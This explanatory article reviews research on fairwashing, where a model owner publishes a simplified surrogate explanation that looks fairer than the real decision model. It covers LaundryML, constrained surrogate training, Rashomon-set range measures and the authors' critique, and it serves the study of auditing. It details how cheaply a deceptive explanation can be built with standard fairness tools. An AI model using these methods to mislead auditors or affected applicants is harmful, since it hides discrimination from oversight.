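# Sébastien Gambs and colleagues on measuring the risk of fairwashing (NeurIPS 2021)

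## What fairwashing is and how a fair-looking explanation is made

Fairwashing means making an unfair machine-learning model look fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, defined it as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". They studied one form of it, in which the model's owner publishes a simple account of how the model decides, and the account is fairer than the model. (Some papers on auditing also use the word for sending auditors altered decisions.) Two years later Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tried to measure how much an owner can fairwash a model by publishing such an account.

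Suppose a bank uses a trained model to decide who gets a loan, and the model approves men more often than women. Some of the women it rejects complain, and the bank has to explain its refusals. It could hand over the model, but that may be a collection of hundreds of decision trees which nobody can read, and the bank may regard it as a trade secret. So the bank trains a second, much simpler model to copy the first one's decisions, and shows the women that instead. Training a simple copy is a standard and respectable method, but many simple models copy the original about equally well, and the bank can look for one that treats men and women nearly alike. The women then read a short set of rules in which sex plays hardly any part, and the rules still match most of the bank's decisions.

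Sébastien Gambs is a computer scientist who joined the Université du Québec à Montréal in 2016 and has held a Canada Research Chair in privacy-preserving and ethical analysis of big data since December 2017, according to a university biography. Gambs co-wrote the 2019 and 2021 papers and a 2022 paper on detecting fairwashing.

In 2019 Aïvodji and colleagues saw a legal loophole, because European rules called for explanations without giving precise directions on what made one valid. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since narrowed that gap in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a customer whom a phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The judges held that people can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. A model that a bank built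 afterwards to look fair is not what the bank applied, so a fairwashed explanation is hard to reconcile with that ruling, although the judges set no test of how closely a simplified account must match the real system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions based on listed high-risk systems, where no other EU law already provides one. The list includes credit scoring of individuals, as the leasing federation Leaseurope notes. The Act, including Article 86, became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify such systems as high-risk start only on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). It is therefore unclear what practical force Article 86 has before then.

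### Fidelity and unfairness

The bank's real model is the **black-box model**, written b. For each applicant x, it gives a decision b(x), which is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. Outsiders can see the decisions but not how the model reaches them. The simple copy is the **explanation model**, written e and also called a surrogate. It may be a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the applicant's features with a cut-off), a decision tree, or a rule list. A rule list is a chain of if-then rules read from the top. The first rule that fits the applicant determines the decision, and a default decision applies if no rule fits.

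The **suing group**, X, consists of the people whose decisions the bank builds the explanation model to explain. The name comes from the scenario in the 2019 paper, where a group of people complain together and one explanation has to serve for all of them. **Fidelity** is the share of that group for whom the two models agree:

fidelity(e) = (number of people x in X with e(x) = b(x)) ÷ (number of people in X)

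Fidelity is the share of decisions on which the explanation model agrees with the black-box model, so at a fidelity of 0.95 they agree on 95 of every 100. It doesn't measure whether those decisions are correct, so a close copy of a bad model has high fidelity. Because fidelity compares only outcomes, two models can refuse the same people on quite different grounds and still have a fidelity of 1.

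Aïvodji and colleagues used four statistical measures of **unfairness** in 2021. Each compares two groups, G = 0 and G = 1, and is 0 when there is no gap between them. The simplest is the statistical parity gap, the absolute difference between P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0) and P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1), where Ŷ is the model's prediction. For the bank, this is the absolute difference between the approval rates of men and women. The other three measures also use Y, the true outcome, which here would be 1 for someone who repays and 0 for someone who defaults. The table describes all four in the bank's terms. Its last two columns give the gaps for two neural networks used as black-box models in the 2021 paper. One was trained on US census records (Adult Income), and its gaps are between the sexes. The other was trained on records of criminal offenders in Florida (COMPAS), and its gaps are between racial groups.

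| Measure | Whose approval rates one compares across the two groups | Adult Income | COMPAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical parity | everyone | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Predictive equality | people who would default (Y = 0) | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Equal opportunity | people who would repay (Y = 1) | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Equalized odds | both of the above, separately | 0.07 | 0.31 |

Equalized odds requires two gaps to be small at once, and the single number in the table behaves like the larger of the two. The census model has a gap of 16 percentage points by statistical parity but only 6 by equal opportunity, because the two groups in the data also differ in how many people earn a high income. Statistical parity is more practical for an outsider in one respect, because it can be measured without knowing true outcomes, and some of these are never known, such as whether the people a bank refused would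 have repaid.

### LaundryML: a menu of rule lists

The 2019 paper was a proof of concept. It called the process rationalization, by analogy with a person who finds a respectable reason for a decision after making it, and introduced an algorithm for it called LaundryML.

LaundryML starts from CORELS, an existing algorithm that searches for the rule list with the lowest score, where the score is the error rate plus a small penalty for each rule. Aïvodji and colleagues made two changes. They took the labels from the black-box model, so that an "error" is a disagreement with the bank's decision, and they added unfairness to the score:

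score = (1 − β) × errors + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

The user sets λ and β, with β between 0 and 1. At β = 0 the fairness term disappears and the result is an **honest explanation model**, which is built only to imitate the black-box model. As β rises, the gap between the groups shrinks, but the explanation agrees somewhat less with the black-box model. The λ term keeps the list short enough to read.

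LaundryML produces many rule lists instead of a single best one, because one model is rarely the best on two criteria at once. After finding the best list, it searches again once for each condition in that list, with that condition removed from the vocabulary. It puts the new lists in a queue ordered by score, takes out the best one, and repeats the process on it. In the experiments, it stopped at 50 lists per setting. The dishonest owner then picks whichever list is most convenient.

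The authors tried this on two datasets. Adult Income covers 32,561 people from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The ProPublica recidivism data, which the 2021 paper calls COMPAS, has 6,167 records of offenders in Florida from 2013 and 2014, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. The authors split each dataset into a training set for the black-box model, a suing group and a test set. The black-box model was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. For each dataset, they generated 50 rule lists for every combination of six values of β and two of λ, or 600 in total. They discarded every list more than half as unfair as the black-box model and kept the most faithful of the rest.

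On Adult Income, the winning list cut the statistical parity gap between men and women from 0.13 to 0.058 and agreed with 90.8% of the black-box model's decisions. On the recidivism data, the gap between racial groups fell from 0.17 to 0.080, with a fidelity of 74.8%.

The first of these is a convincing fairwash, and the second is much less convincing. An explanation that contradicts one decision in four would give many members of the suing group a set of rules under which they should have received a different decision. The authors required fidelity to be "high" for a rationalization to count as fairwashing but gave no threshold.

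The authors also tested the models with FairML, an auditing tool that ranks a model's input features by how much they influence its predictions, using only the model's outputs. For Adult Income, being male ranked second in the random forest but last in the rule list. On the recidivism data, being Caucasian dropped from fifth in the original model to thirteenth in the rule list. An auditor who ran a standard tool on the explanation model, believing it represented the real one, would therefore have been reassured. In an appendix, the authors repeated the Adult Income experiment with other fairness measures and three other kinds of black-box model, and each time they found rule lists that could be used for fairwashing.

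A second version of LaundryML explains a single refusal. It takes the applicant's nearest neighbours in the data, a tenth of the suing group, and looks for a rule list that gives the applicant the same decision as the black-box model while being fair among those neighbours. The authors applied it to 2,634 women in Adult Income whom the model had rejected and whose neighbourhoods showed a gap above 0.05. With β at 0.9, they found a rule list for every woman that agreed with the rejection and had no gap. These two conditions are easy to meet together, because a list that rejects everybody in the neighbourhood meets both. Meeting them does not make an explanation persuasive, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Explaining a whole group with one model is harder, and the 2021 paper addresses that task.

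Just before its conclusion, the 2019 paper notes that in preliminary experiments the rule lists had slightly lower fidelity on the test set than on the suing group. The authors took this to mean that the explanation was tailored to the people it was made for, and might serve less well if new people joined the complaint. This suggests that a fairwasher could be caught by testing the explanation on a second group of people, kept secret, to see whether its fidelity drops. The 2021 paper examines whether the drop is large enough to be useful, and a similar question about what happens when the bank replaces its black-box model.

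### From a menu to a curve

For that, a menu of rule lists is an awkward instrument. The weight β has no direct meaning. An owner who sets it to 0.5 finds out only afterwards how fair the resulting list is, and a different β on a different dataset may give the same unfairness. In 2021 Aïvodji and colleagues therefore turned the unfairness into a limit that the user states in advance:

minimize the average of loss(e(x), b(x)) over the suing group, subject to unfairness(e) ≤ ε

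The loss penalizes disagreement with the black-box model. (Training a logistic regression by counting disagreements directly is hard, so in practice one uses a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy.) The number ε is the largest gap the owner will accept. At ε = 1 the limit has no effect, and the solution is the honest explanation model. At ε = 0.05 the solution is the most faithful model of its class with a gap of at most five percentage points.

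The authors solved this for 300 values of ε between 0 and 1. For each, they recorded the fidelity and unfairness the model actually reached, then dropped every model that another model beat on one measure and at least matched on the other. The remaining models form a curve of the best available trade-offs. If fidelity falls steeply as ε shrinks, a fair-looking explanation has to disagree with the black-box model often, and somebody may notice. If the curve stays flat, an explanation can look fair with almost no loss of fidelity. The authors use **manipulability** to mean how much fidelity an explanation model can keep under a limit on its unfairness.

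A fairwashed explanation has to stay within the limit on unfairness and also have high fidelity to the black-box model. The 2021 paper formally defines a fairwashing attack as finding any interpretable model that is fairer than the black-box model. The rule "refuse everyone" meets that definition because it treats all groups identically, and if the bank refuses 80% of applicants, the rule has a fidelity of 80%. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how unevenly the decisions are split between approvals and refusals, and a fairwashed explanation is interesting only if its fidelity is much higher than that of such a rule.

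Solving the problem takes no special skill. As the authors point out, it is the ordinary problem of training a model under a fairness constraint, except that the black-box model's decisions replace the true outcomes. Researchers have spent years building tools for training fairer models, and those tools work just as well here. For rule lists, the authors used FairCORELS, a version of CORELS with fairness constraints. For logistic regression and decision trees, they used a method from Fairlearn, a public software library. Each value of ε took about five minutes on a single processor of an ordinary computer, so all 300 take about a day. A bank that already knows what gap it wants to show needs to run only one value.

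### Why the price in fidelity is low

A short calculation, which is not in either paper, shows how a model can halve a large gap and still agree with the original nearly everywhere.

Suppose the smaller of the two groups makes up a share p of all applicants, and the black-box model has a statistical parity gap of D. The owner wants an explanation model with a gap of e. Changing one decision in a group moves that group's approval rate by one over the size of the group, so a change counts for most in the smaller group. The cheapest way to close the gap is then to change decisions only there, all in the same direction. The gap has to shrink by D − e, which takes at least

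(D − e) × p

of all decisions. No explanation model with a gap of e can disagree with the black-box model less than this.

The neural network on COMPAS had D = 0.28. If the owner wants to halve that to e = 0.14, and the smaller group is 40% of the total (a round figure for illustration), the explanation must change at least 0.14 × 0.40 = 0.056, or 5.6%, of decisions, so fidelity can reach at most 94.4%. Out of 1,000 applicants, 400 belong to the smaller group and 600 to the larger. If the black-box model approves 30% of the first and 58% of the second, that is 120 and 348 people. Approving 56 more from the smaller group raises its rate to 44% and reduces the gap to 14 points. Refusing people in the larger group instead would take 84 changes. Even closing the gap entirely takes only 112 changes, which allows fidelity of up to 88.8%.

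The gap is a difference between rates within groups, while fidelity is an average over everybody, so the gap can shrink without changing most people's decisions. The minimum number of changes is even lower for equal opportunity, which counts only the people who would repay. If they are half of each group, cutting that gap by the same amount requires changing 2.8% of decisions instead of 5.6%. In the example, all 56 changes fall on the smaller group and affect 14% of its members. The bank refused these people, but its own explanation would have approved them.

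The calculation gives an upper limit that a real explanation model may not reach. A short rule list cannot change its answer for only 56 chosen people, because each rule applies to everyone who fits it. It also makes many mistakes in copying the black-box model, even when fairness is not a goal. In the 2019 results, cutting the gap on the recidivism data from 0.17 to 0.080 required changing at most 4.5% of decisions, since the smaller group cannot exceed half of the people, yet the chosen rule list disagreed with the black-box model on 25.2%. On Adult Income, the required change was at most 3.6% and the actual disagreement was 9.2%. Most of the disagreement in both cases probably arises because rule lists are crude, so an honest one would have it too. The right comparison for a fairwashed model is therefore an honest one, since an auditor who expects a simple model to get some decisions wrong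 has no reason to be suspicious unless the fairwashed model gets noticeably more wrong.

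## What the experiments found on the suing group, on new people and on other models

In 2021 Aïvodji and colleagues ran the attack on four datasets. Two came from the 2019 paper. Adult Income has a gap between the sexes, and COMPAS, by far the smallest of the four, has a gap between racial groups. The other two were new. Default Credit covers about 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, and the task is to predict who will fail to pay. Its groups are men and women. Bank Marketing covers more than 40,000 customers of a Portuguese bank, and the task is to predict who will open a savings deposit after a sales call. Its groups differ by age.

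Gambs and colleagues split each dataset at random. They used 67% to train the black-box model, 16.5% as the suing group and 16.5% as a test set of people whose data was not used to train either model. The suing group had about 1,000 people for COMPAS and about 5,000 for Default Credit.

On each dataset, Gambs and colleagues trained four black-box models: a neural network, a random forest, AdaBoost and XGBoost. Like a random forest, AdaBoost and XGBoost combine many small models, but they train them one after another so that each corrects earlier mistakes. The researchers explained each black-box model with a logistic regression, a decision tree and a rule list, under each of the four unfairness measures. This gives 192 combinations, each with its own trade-off curve. The published results are averages over ten repetitions.

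### Halving the gap on the suing group

In the main result, logistic regressions with less than half the unfairness of the black-box model had fidelity above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on Bank Marketing, 90% on Default Credit and 81% on COMPAS. Each figure is the minimum across the four black-box models under statistical parity, the hardest of the four fairness measures to satisfy.

The proper comparison is with the fidelity of an honest explanation, which the paper's appendix gives only indirectly, as a percentage change. The table shows this fidelity, calculated from that change, for the neural networks. The last column gives the approximate fidelity of an "explanation" that predicts the more common outcome for everyone, a comparison the paper does not make.

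| Dataset | Statistical parity gap of the neural network | Fidelity, honest logistic regression | Fidelity, logistic regression with half the gap | Fidelity, same answer for everybody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult Income | 0.16 | 94.6% | 93.0% | about 76% |
| COMPAS | 0.28 | 93.9% | 81.5% | about 55% |
| Default Credit | 0.03 | 91.7% | 93.5% | about 78% |
| Bank Marketing | 0.09 | 97.7% | 97.2% | about 89% |

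The worrying case is Adult Income, where the owner halves a gap of 16 percentage points and loses less than two points of fidelity. With a rule list the loss is only about a tenth of a point, because even a rule list built without fairwashing copies this neural network poorly, with about 87% fidelity.

On COMPAS, fairwashing a logistic regression raises its disagreement with the neural network from about 6% of people to more than 18%. Changing the type of explanation model doesn't help the owner much, since agreement still falls from about 97% to 89% for a decision tree and from 91% to 85% for a rule list. An auditor who has the suing group's data and the decisions they received could train an honest logistic regression, see that it agrees with the network on 94% of people, and ask why the owner's version agrees on only 81.5%. COMPAS has the most unfairness to hide, and hiding it reduces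 agreement the most there, as one would expect from the arithmetic of the gap. The headline figure of 81%, which sounds fairly high, doesn't show this loss.

The Default Credit row has a different problem. Its black-box models had gaps of only 0.01 to 0.04 on the suing group, depending on the measure and the model. Halving a statistical parity gap of 0.03 requires changing fewer than 1% of decisions. There was almost no unfairness to hide, so high fidelity on this dataset is weak evidence of risk.

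In the same row, the fairwashed logistic regression is more faithful than the honest one for all four black-box models. This can't be true of the best possible models, because a limit on unfairness only removes candidates, and a search without the limit could have picked the same model. The most likely reason is that the training method minimizes a smooth substitute for disagreements, so the honest model it found was not the most faithful one available. Whatever the reason, the honest baseline for fidelity on Default Credit is too low, which also casts some doubt on small differences elsewhere in the table.

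### Compared with an explanation that always says no

An explanation that always predicts no has no gap, like the bank's rule "refuse everyone". Its fidelity is the share of people for whom the black-box model predicts no. The paper doesn't publish that share, so the last column of the table uses the share of people in the data whose true outcome was no. The ratio between the two outcomes is 3.18 to 1 in Adult Income and 1.22 to 1 in COMPAS, according to *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning* (2022). For Default Credit, OpenML, a public repository of datasets, lists 77.88% of customers as not defaulting. In Bank Marketing, roughly one customer in nine said yes.

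The four datasets differ less when measured against this baseline than they do in raw fidelity. On Bank Marketing, always answering no fails to match about 11% of decisions and the fairwashed logistic regression fails to match about 3%, a reduction of three quarters. The reduction is from 24% to 7%, or about 70%, on Adult Income, and from 45% to 18.5%, or about 60%, on COMPAS. Relative to the baseline, 97% fidelity on Bank Marketing is therefore only slightly better than 93% on Adult Income.

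These reductions probably overstate how well the explanation models do. Classifiers trained for accuracy often predict a rare outcome less often than it occurs, and a black-box model that does so agrees with "always no" more often than the base rate implies. The concern is greatest for Default Credit, where the black-box models were right about 80% to 81% of the time on new people, only two or three percentage points better than predicting that nobody defaults. Still, on Adult Income and COMPAS, the fairwashed explanations clearly do more than repeat the most common answer.

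### Trying the explanation on new people

In the second experiment, Aïvodji and colleagues took the explanation models they had trained on the suing group, measured their fidelity and unfairness on the test set, and found a similar trade-off. An explanation that looked fair and faithful for the suing group generally looked fair and faithful for new people too, so the owner could go on using it to justify later decisions. An auditor therefore has little hope of exposing a tailored explanation by trying it on a second group of people, which had seemed possible after fidelity dropped slightly on the test set in 2019.

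This is to be expected, because a logistic regression or a short rule list has few adjustable parts and the suing groups had a thousand people or more, so the explanations could hardly memorize individuals. The two groups were also random draws from the same data, and the black-box models treated them nearly alike. The neural network on COMPAS, for example, had a statistical parity gap of 0.28 in both. With about 1,000 people in each group and a fidelity near 81.5%, sampling error alone gives the difference between the groups a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so an auditor could conclude little from a drop of two or three points. An honest explanation can also lose a little fidelity on new people.

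The random draw is also the least realistic part of this experiment. *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), the later paper on detection by Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, including Aïvodji and Gambs, describes the suing group as users who demand an explanation for the outcomes they received. People seldom demand an explanation for a loan they got, so most real complainants would be people the bank refused. This changes the problem in ways the 2021 experiments don't explore.

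If the bank refused every member of the group, the black-box model has no statistical parity gap among them, and "refuse everyone" explains their decisions with 100% fidelity. That explanation would fail on a second group that included successful applicants. An explanation fitted mainly to refusals might also fail there, though less completely, and the auditor's test would again be somewhat effective. A careful bank would anticipate this and train the explanation on a cross-section of its customers, which it has and the complainants do not. The experiment is a fair model of that careful bank, or of a regulator who samples applicants at random, but it probably overstates how well the deception holds up when rejected applicants face a careless bank.

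### Replacing the black-box model

The third experiment tested whether an explanation built to disguise one black-box model fits other models badly. If it does, an auditor could detect the disguise when a bank retrains its model, by checking whether the published explanation still fits the new version. Gambs and colleagues compared each explanation model with the three black-box models it had not been trained to imitate.

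The paper's example uses Adult Income and limits the predictive equality gap to 0.05. A logistic regression that matched 95% of the neural network's decisions also matched 94% of AdaBoost's, 95% of the random forest's and 93% of XGBoost's. An owner who replaced the neural network with any of these models could keep the same logistic regression as the explanation.

This example is less striking than it looks, because the neural network's own predictive equality gap was only 0.06, so meeting the limit of 0.05 required only a small reduction. The finding also held in a harder test on the same data, reported in the appendix. With the statistical parity gap limited to 0.05, less than a third of the neural network's 0.16, the logistic regression matched 92% of the decisions of each of the neural network, AdaBoost and the random forest, and 90% of XGBoost's.

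Explanations did not always transfer to other models. Gambs and colleagues left a table cell blank wherever an explanation failed to transfer within the set unfairness limit, and some tables have many blanks. With the equalized odds gap limited to 0.03 on Adult Income, logistic regressions transferred in only one of the twelve pairings of different black-box models. On COMPAS, with the statistical parity gap limited to 0.1, the logistic regression built for the neural network transferred to none of the other three models. This failure is puzzling, because an explanation's statistical parity gap doesn't depend on which black-box model it explains. The filled cells show gaps of 0.09 and 0.10, so the explanations behind the blanks may have exceeded the limit only slightly.

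Much of the transfer follows from the fact that the black-box models resemble each other. On Adult Income, any two of them gave the same decision for 95% or 96% of people. An explanation e can disagree with a second model b₂ only on someone for whom e disagrees with the first model b₁, or for whom b₁ and b₂ disagree. Hence

fidelity of e to b₂ ≥ fidelity of e to b₁ + agreement between b₁ and b₂ − 1

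For the neural network and AdaBoost in the paper's example, this guarantees at least 0.95 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.90. The guarantee doesn't depend on fairwashing, so it also holds for an honest explanation.

The explanation and AdaBoost actually agreed on 94% of people, which leaves four points to explain. There are only two possible decisions, so whenever the explanation and AdaBoost both differ from the neural network, they agree with each other. Each differed from the neural network on 5% of people, and they differed from each other on 6%. Both must therefore have differed from the neural network on the same people in about 2% of cases, (5 + 5 − 6) ÷ 2, whereas chance would give 0.25%. This estimate is rough because the published figures are rounded. It suggests that the neural network makes some unusual decisions that neither AdaBoost nor the simple explanation reproduces, and that the explanation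 captures mostly what the black-box models have in common.

All four models learned the same task from the same records. A bank's next model might use newer data or follow a change in lending policy, and agree with the old one much less. If the two agreed on only 80% of people, an explanation with 95% fidelity to the old model could have fidelity as low as 75% to the new one. The auditor might then see a large drop. But an honest explanation of the old model could drop just as far, so the drop would show that the bank had changed its model, not whether the explanation had been dishonest. The test is therefore a poor one even where transfer fails.

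### True outcomes or the model's own predictions

All the unfairness measures except statistical parity depend on people's outcomes, and the 2021 paper is inconsistent about where those outcomes come from. It defines the measures using the true outcome Y, but its formal statement of the attack and its account of the second experiment use the black-box model's predictions instead.

Equal opportunity compares approval rates among people who deserve approval, so the result depends heavily on who counts as deserving. If they are the people the bank's model approved, any faithful copy of the model approves nearly all of them in both groups, and its gap is close to zero however unfair the bank is. The same happens with predictive equality among the people the bank refused. An honest explanation would therefore pass without manipulation.

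The published numbers suggest that Gambs and colleagues measured unfairness against the black-box model's predictions rather than true outcomes. On COMPAS, halving the statistical parity gap reduced the logistic regressions' fidelity by 11% to 13%. Halving the gap in any of the other three measures changed fidelity by at most 0.2%, although the neural network's gap in predictive equality was 0.31. It is hard to see how halving such a gap could have so little effect on fidelity if the gap were measured against true outcomes. The transfer tables also point to predictions. On Adult Income, with equalized odds limited to 0.1, a logistic regression built to explain the random forest had a gap of 0.03 when compared with the random forest and 0.08 when compared with AdaBoost. The logistic regression's decisions and the true outcomes are the same in both comparisons, so a gap based on true outcomes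 should not change. Under statistical parity, the corresponding figures are all 0.1.

The gaps reported for the black-box models, however, must come from true outcomes, since a model compared with its own predictions would have a gap of exactly zero on predictive equality, equal opportunity and equalized odds. If this reading is right, the paper compares two different quantities for these three measures, and those results, including its example of transfer, provide little evidence about how easy fairwashing is. The results for statistical parity are unaffected.

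In 2022 Shamsabadi and colleagues used only statistical parity, partly for this reason. They noted that an auditor would not realistically have the true outcomes, and called it "paradoxical" to treat the predictions of a model assumed to be unfair as the truth.

Aïvodji and colleagues acknowledge that fidelity is a limited measure of an explanation's quality. It doesn't reflect the grounds for a decision, and it is an average over everybody. A fidelity of 93% may therefore mean that the explanation fails to match the model's decisions for 7% of each group, or for hardly anyone in one group and a far larger share of the other.

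## The range of unfairness among equally faithful explanations

Fairwashing can reduce fidelity so little that an auditor who checks only fidelity will miss it. In the last part of the 2021 paper, Aïvodji and colleagues therefore tried measuring the risk another way, by fixing the fidelity and asking how fair, and how unfair, an explanation model with that fidelity can be.

### Many models with nearly the same error

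The idea goes back to the statistician Breiman (2001), who called it the **Rashomon effect**, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts about an incident but tell very different stories. His main example is a linear regression that may use only five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Each equation gives a different account of which variables matter, and their errors are too close to show which is right.

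The **Rashomon set** is the collection of such models. It depends on a class of models F (all logistic regressions, for example), a loss L, a reference model f* and a tolerance τ:

Rashomon set = all models f in F with L(f) ≤ (1 + τ) × L(f*)

If the reference model has a loss of 0.20 and the tolerance is 5%, the set contains every model in the class with a loss of up to 1.05 × 0.20 = 0.21. Because the tolerance is relative, it becomes stricter as the reference model improves. With a reference loss of 0.05, the limit is only 0.0525.

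These sets can be enormous. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues estimated that on Adult Income, at the loosest tolerance they tried, the number of models in the set grows by about 22% with each person added to the data. At that rate, a dataset of 100 people gives more than 400 million models. Researchers therefore often search for the extremes of a set without listing its members.

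Most work on Rashomon sets measures loss against true outcomes, so the models in a set are about equally accurate. The fairwashing paper instead measures loss as disagreement with the black-box model, so the set contains explanation models that imitate the black-box model about equally well, regardless of how often that model is wrong.

On COMPAS, the neural network was right about only 68% of people. Two models can disagree about someone only if at least one of them is wrong, so two models with that accuracy could disagree on up to 64% of people. Two explanation models that each match the neural network on 94% of people can disagree on at most 12%. Equally faithful explanations can therefore differ much less than equally accurate models, and findings about one don't carry over directly to the other.

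### FaiRS, a tool for comparing a model with its alternatives

The fairwashing paper borrows a method called FaiRS (Fairness in the Rashomon Set) from *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021). Coston and colleagues meant it for models already in use. A bank could use it to replace its credit score with a fairer one that predicts about as well. A regulator could use it to test a "business necessity" defence, in which a company argues that it needs a model despite its unequal effects. That argument is hard to sustain if another model predicts equally well with a smaller gap between groups.

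FaiRS takes the existing model's average loss, adds a tolerance, and treats the result as a cap. It then searches for the model under the cap with the lowest signed disparity, and again for the one with the highest. A signed disparity is one group's average prediction minus the other's, so a negative value is a gap in the opposite direction. The search for the lowest value works on the sum

disparity + λ × (loss − cap)

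When a candidate's loss is above the cap, the algorithm raises λ, so the next candidate has to fit the data better. When the loss is below the cap, it lowers λ, which gives more weight to disparity. The algorithm returns a random mixture of models, which Coston and colleagues reduce to a mixture of at most two.

They tried FaiRS on COMPAS, the commercial risk score that gives the dataset its name. They fitted logistic regressions that used only a defendant's age and number of prior offences, and capped the loss at 1% above that of COMPAS. Across this set of good models, the difference in average predicted risk between black and white defendants ranged from −0.060 to 0.120, compared with 0.194 for COMPAS.

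The same was true when they looked separately at people who reoffended (0.049 to 0.125, against 0.156 for COMPAS) and people who did not (0.044 to 0.117, against 0.174). Both ranges lie above zero, so none of the models removed the gap.

COMPAS could fall outside the range because it uses up to 137 features, most of them not public, so it may not belong to the class of models that Coston and colleagues searched. Similarly, a black-box model's own gap can fall outside the range of its simple explanations because the model may not belong to the class of simple models used to explain it.

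### The range for explanation models

Aïvodji and colleagues kept the search and replaced the true outcomes with the black-box model's decisions:

minimize unfairness(e) over the suing group, subject to average loss(e(x), b(x)) ≤ v

The number v is the cap on loss. This version is easier to solve in one respect, because the black-box model's decision is known for everyone in the suing group. Coston and colleagues needed extra steps to estimate true outcomes that a lender never observes.

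Gambs and colleagues used logistic regressions as explanations, explored fidelities from 70% to 98%, and measured unfairness by statistical parity. For the neural networks, the range of unfairness was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS. They took this to mean that manipulability is higher on Adult Income, which is consistent with their earlier finding that halving the unfairness gap reduced fidelity much less there.

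Suppose a bank's model has an unfairness gap of 0.20. If explanations with 95% fidelity have gaps from −0.02 to 0.30, the bank can publish a faithful explanation that shows practically no gap. If the gaps range from 0.10 to 0.30, the bank can halve the gap it shows. If they range from 0.17 to 0.23, every faithful explanation shows roughly the model's actual unfairness, and fairwashing fails.

The risk therefore depends on how close the range comes to zero. Its width can be misleading. For example, a range of 0.15 to 0.45 is wider than one of 0 to 0.20 but much less useful to a dishonest bank. Aïvodji and colleagues also define the risk by the lowest unfairness in the set, although they compare the two datasets by width.

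### What the measure adds and what it leaves out

The criticisms that follow are not in the 2021 paper. The most basic is that the new problem swaps the objective and the constraint of the old one. The authors previously limited unfairness and looked for the most faithful explanation, but now they limit the loss and look for the fairest. If the lowest loss for a gap of at most 0.05 is 0.07, then the smallest gap for a loss of at most 0.07 is normally 0.05. The lower end of the range is therefore largely the old trade-off curve, found by limiting loss instead of unfairness.

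The authors' choice of caps strengthens this link. According to the appendix, they trained fairwashed explanations with gap limits from 0.01 to 0.10 and used the losses of those explanations as caps. Each set should therefore contain an explanation with a gap of at most 0.10, on both COMPAS and Adult Income. This makes the results' agreement with the earlier experiments unsurprising, and weak as independent confirmation.

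The upper end of the range is new and gives the most unfair explanation that is still faithful. The width of the range is probably most useful for showing how little one can learn about a black-box model from the gap in a single explanation. If equally faithful explanations have gaps anywhere from 0 to 0.35, then an explanation with a gap of 0.10 is poor evidence about the real model, even when the bank is honest. The bank's opponents could also use this freedom to train an explanation that makes the model look worse than it is.

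Another weakness is that the method caps loss, which is only a proxy for fidelity. Suppose two logistic regressions each match the black-box model on 95 of 100 people, with 90% confidence in each matching prediction. On the other five people, the first regression is 60% confident in its mismatched predictions and the second is 90% confident. Their average cross-entropy losses are about 0.15 and 0.22, so a cap of 0.20 admits only the first, although both have a fidelity of 95%. The search can therefore miss a faithful and fair-looking explanation and understate the risk of fairwashing.

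Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of FaiRS and similar methods in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*. Their own method counts errors directly and uses an optimization solver that can prove it has found the true extremes. It takes more computing time, and they trained on samples of only 500 people.

Their results also show how much the range depends on the class of models and the tolerance. On Default Credit, they compared scoring systems, which add up a few whole-number weights, with decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees but whose branches can merge. They set the tolerance as a share of the difference between the best model's loss and that of a model that gives everyone the same answer. The table gives the range of the signed statistical parity gap, where a negative value means the model predicts default more often for women.

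| Class of models | Range at 5% tolerance | Range at 20% tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring systems, at most 9 weights | −0.098 to −0.017 | −0.176 to 0.053 |
| Scoring systems, at most 15 weights | −0.185 to 0.077 | −0.236 to 0.137 |
| Decision diagrams, at most 7 nodes | −0.280 to 0.200 | −0.330 to 0.244 |

The average range doesn't reach zero with nine weights and the stricter tolerance, but it does with more weights, a looser tolerance or a richer class of models. These models predict true outcomes and the samples are small, so the numbers are only weak evidence about fairwashing. But the same choices would affect a range for explanations, and a bank could report whichever range makes its position look safest. An auditor would have to fix the class and the tolerance beforehand.

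The tolerance scale that Langlade and colleagues used would work well for measuring fairwashing because it compares every explanation with the rule "refuse everyone", whereas raw fidelity includes no such comparison. Their results also suggest that requiring shorter explanations would leave less room for fairwashing, though short explanations tend to be less faithful.

### Picking a convenient model from the set

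Even a perfectly computed range can show only that a fair-looking explanation was available at 95% fidelity. It can't show whether the bank deliberately looked for one, because an honest training run might produce the same explanation.

In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) study deliberate manipulation of the model that makes the decisions. They define its Rashomon set with the same relative tolerance. They distinguish hard manipulation, in which the developer edits a trained model's parameters, from soft manipulation, in which the developer trains many defensible models and keeps the most convenient one.

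For soft manipulation, they trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models per dataset. They then counted the people for whom at least one model in the set reversed the reference model's decision. At a tolerance of 1%, such people made up 38.4% of COMPAS and 4.6% of Adult Income. At 5%, the shares were 75.8% and 18.3%.

COMPAS thus offers more room for manipulation here, the opposite of the ranking in the fairwashing paper. The two results are compatible because Chou and colleagues count reversals of individual decisions among equally accurate models, and on COMPAS these models can differ more than equally faithful explanations can.

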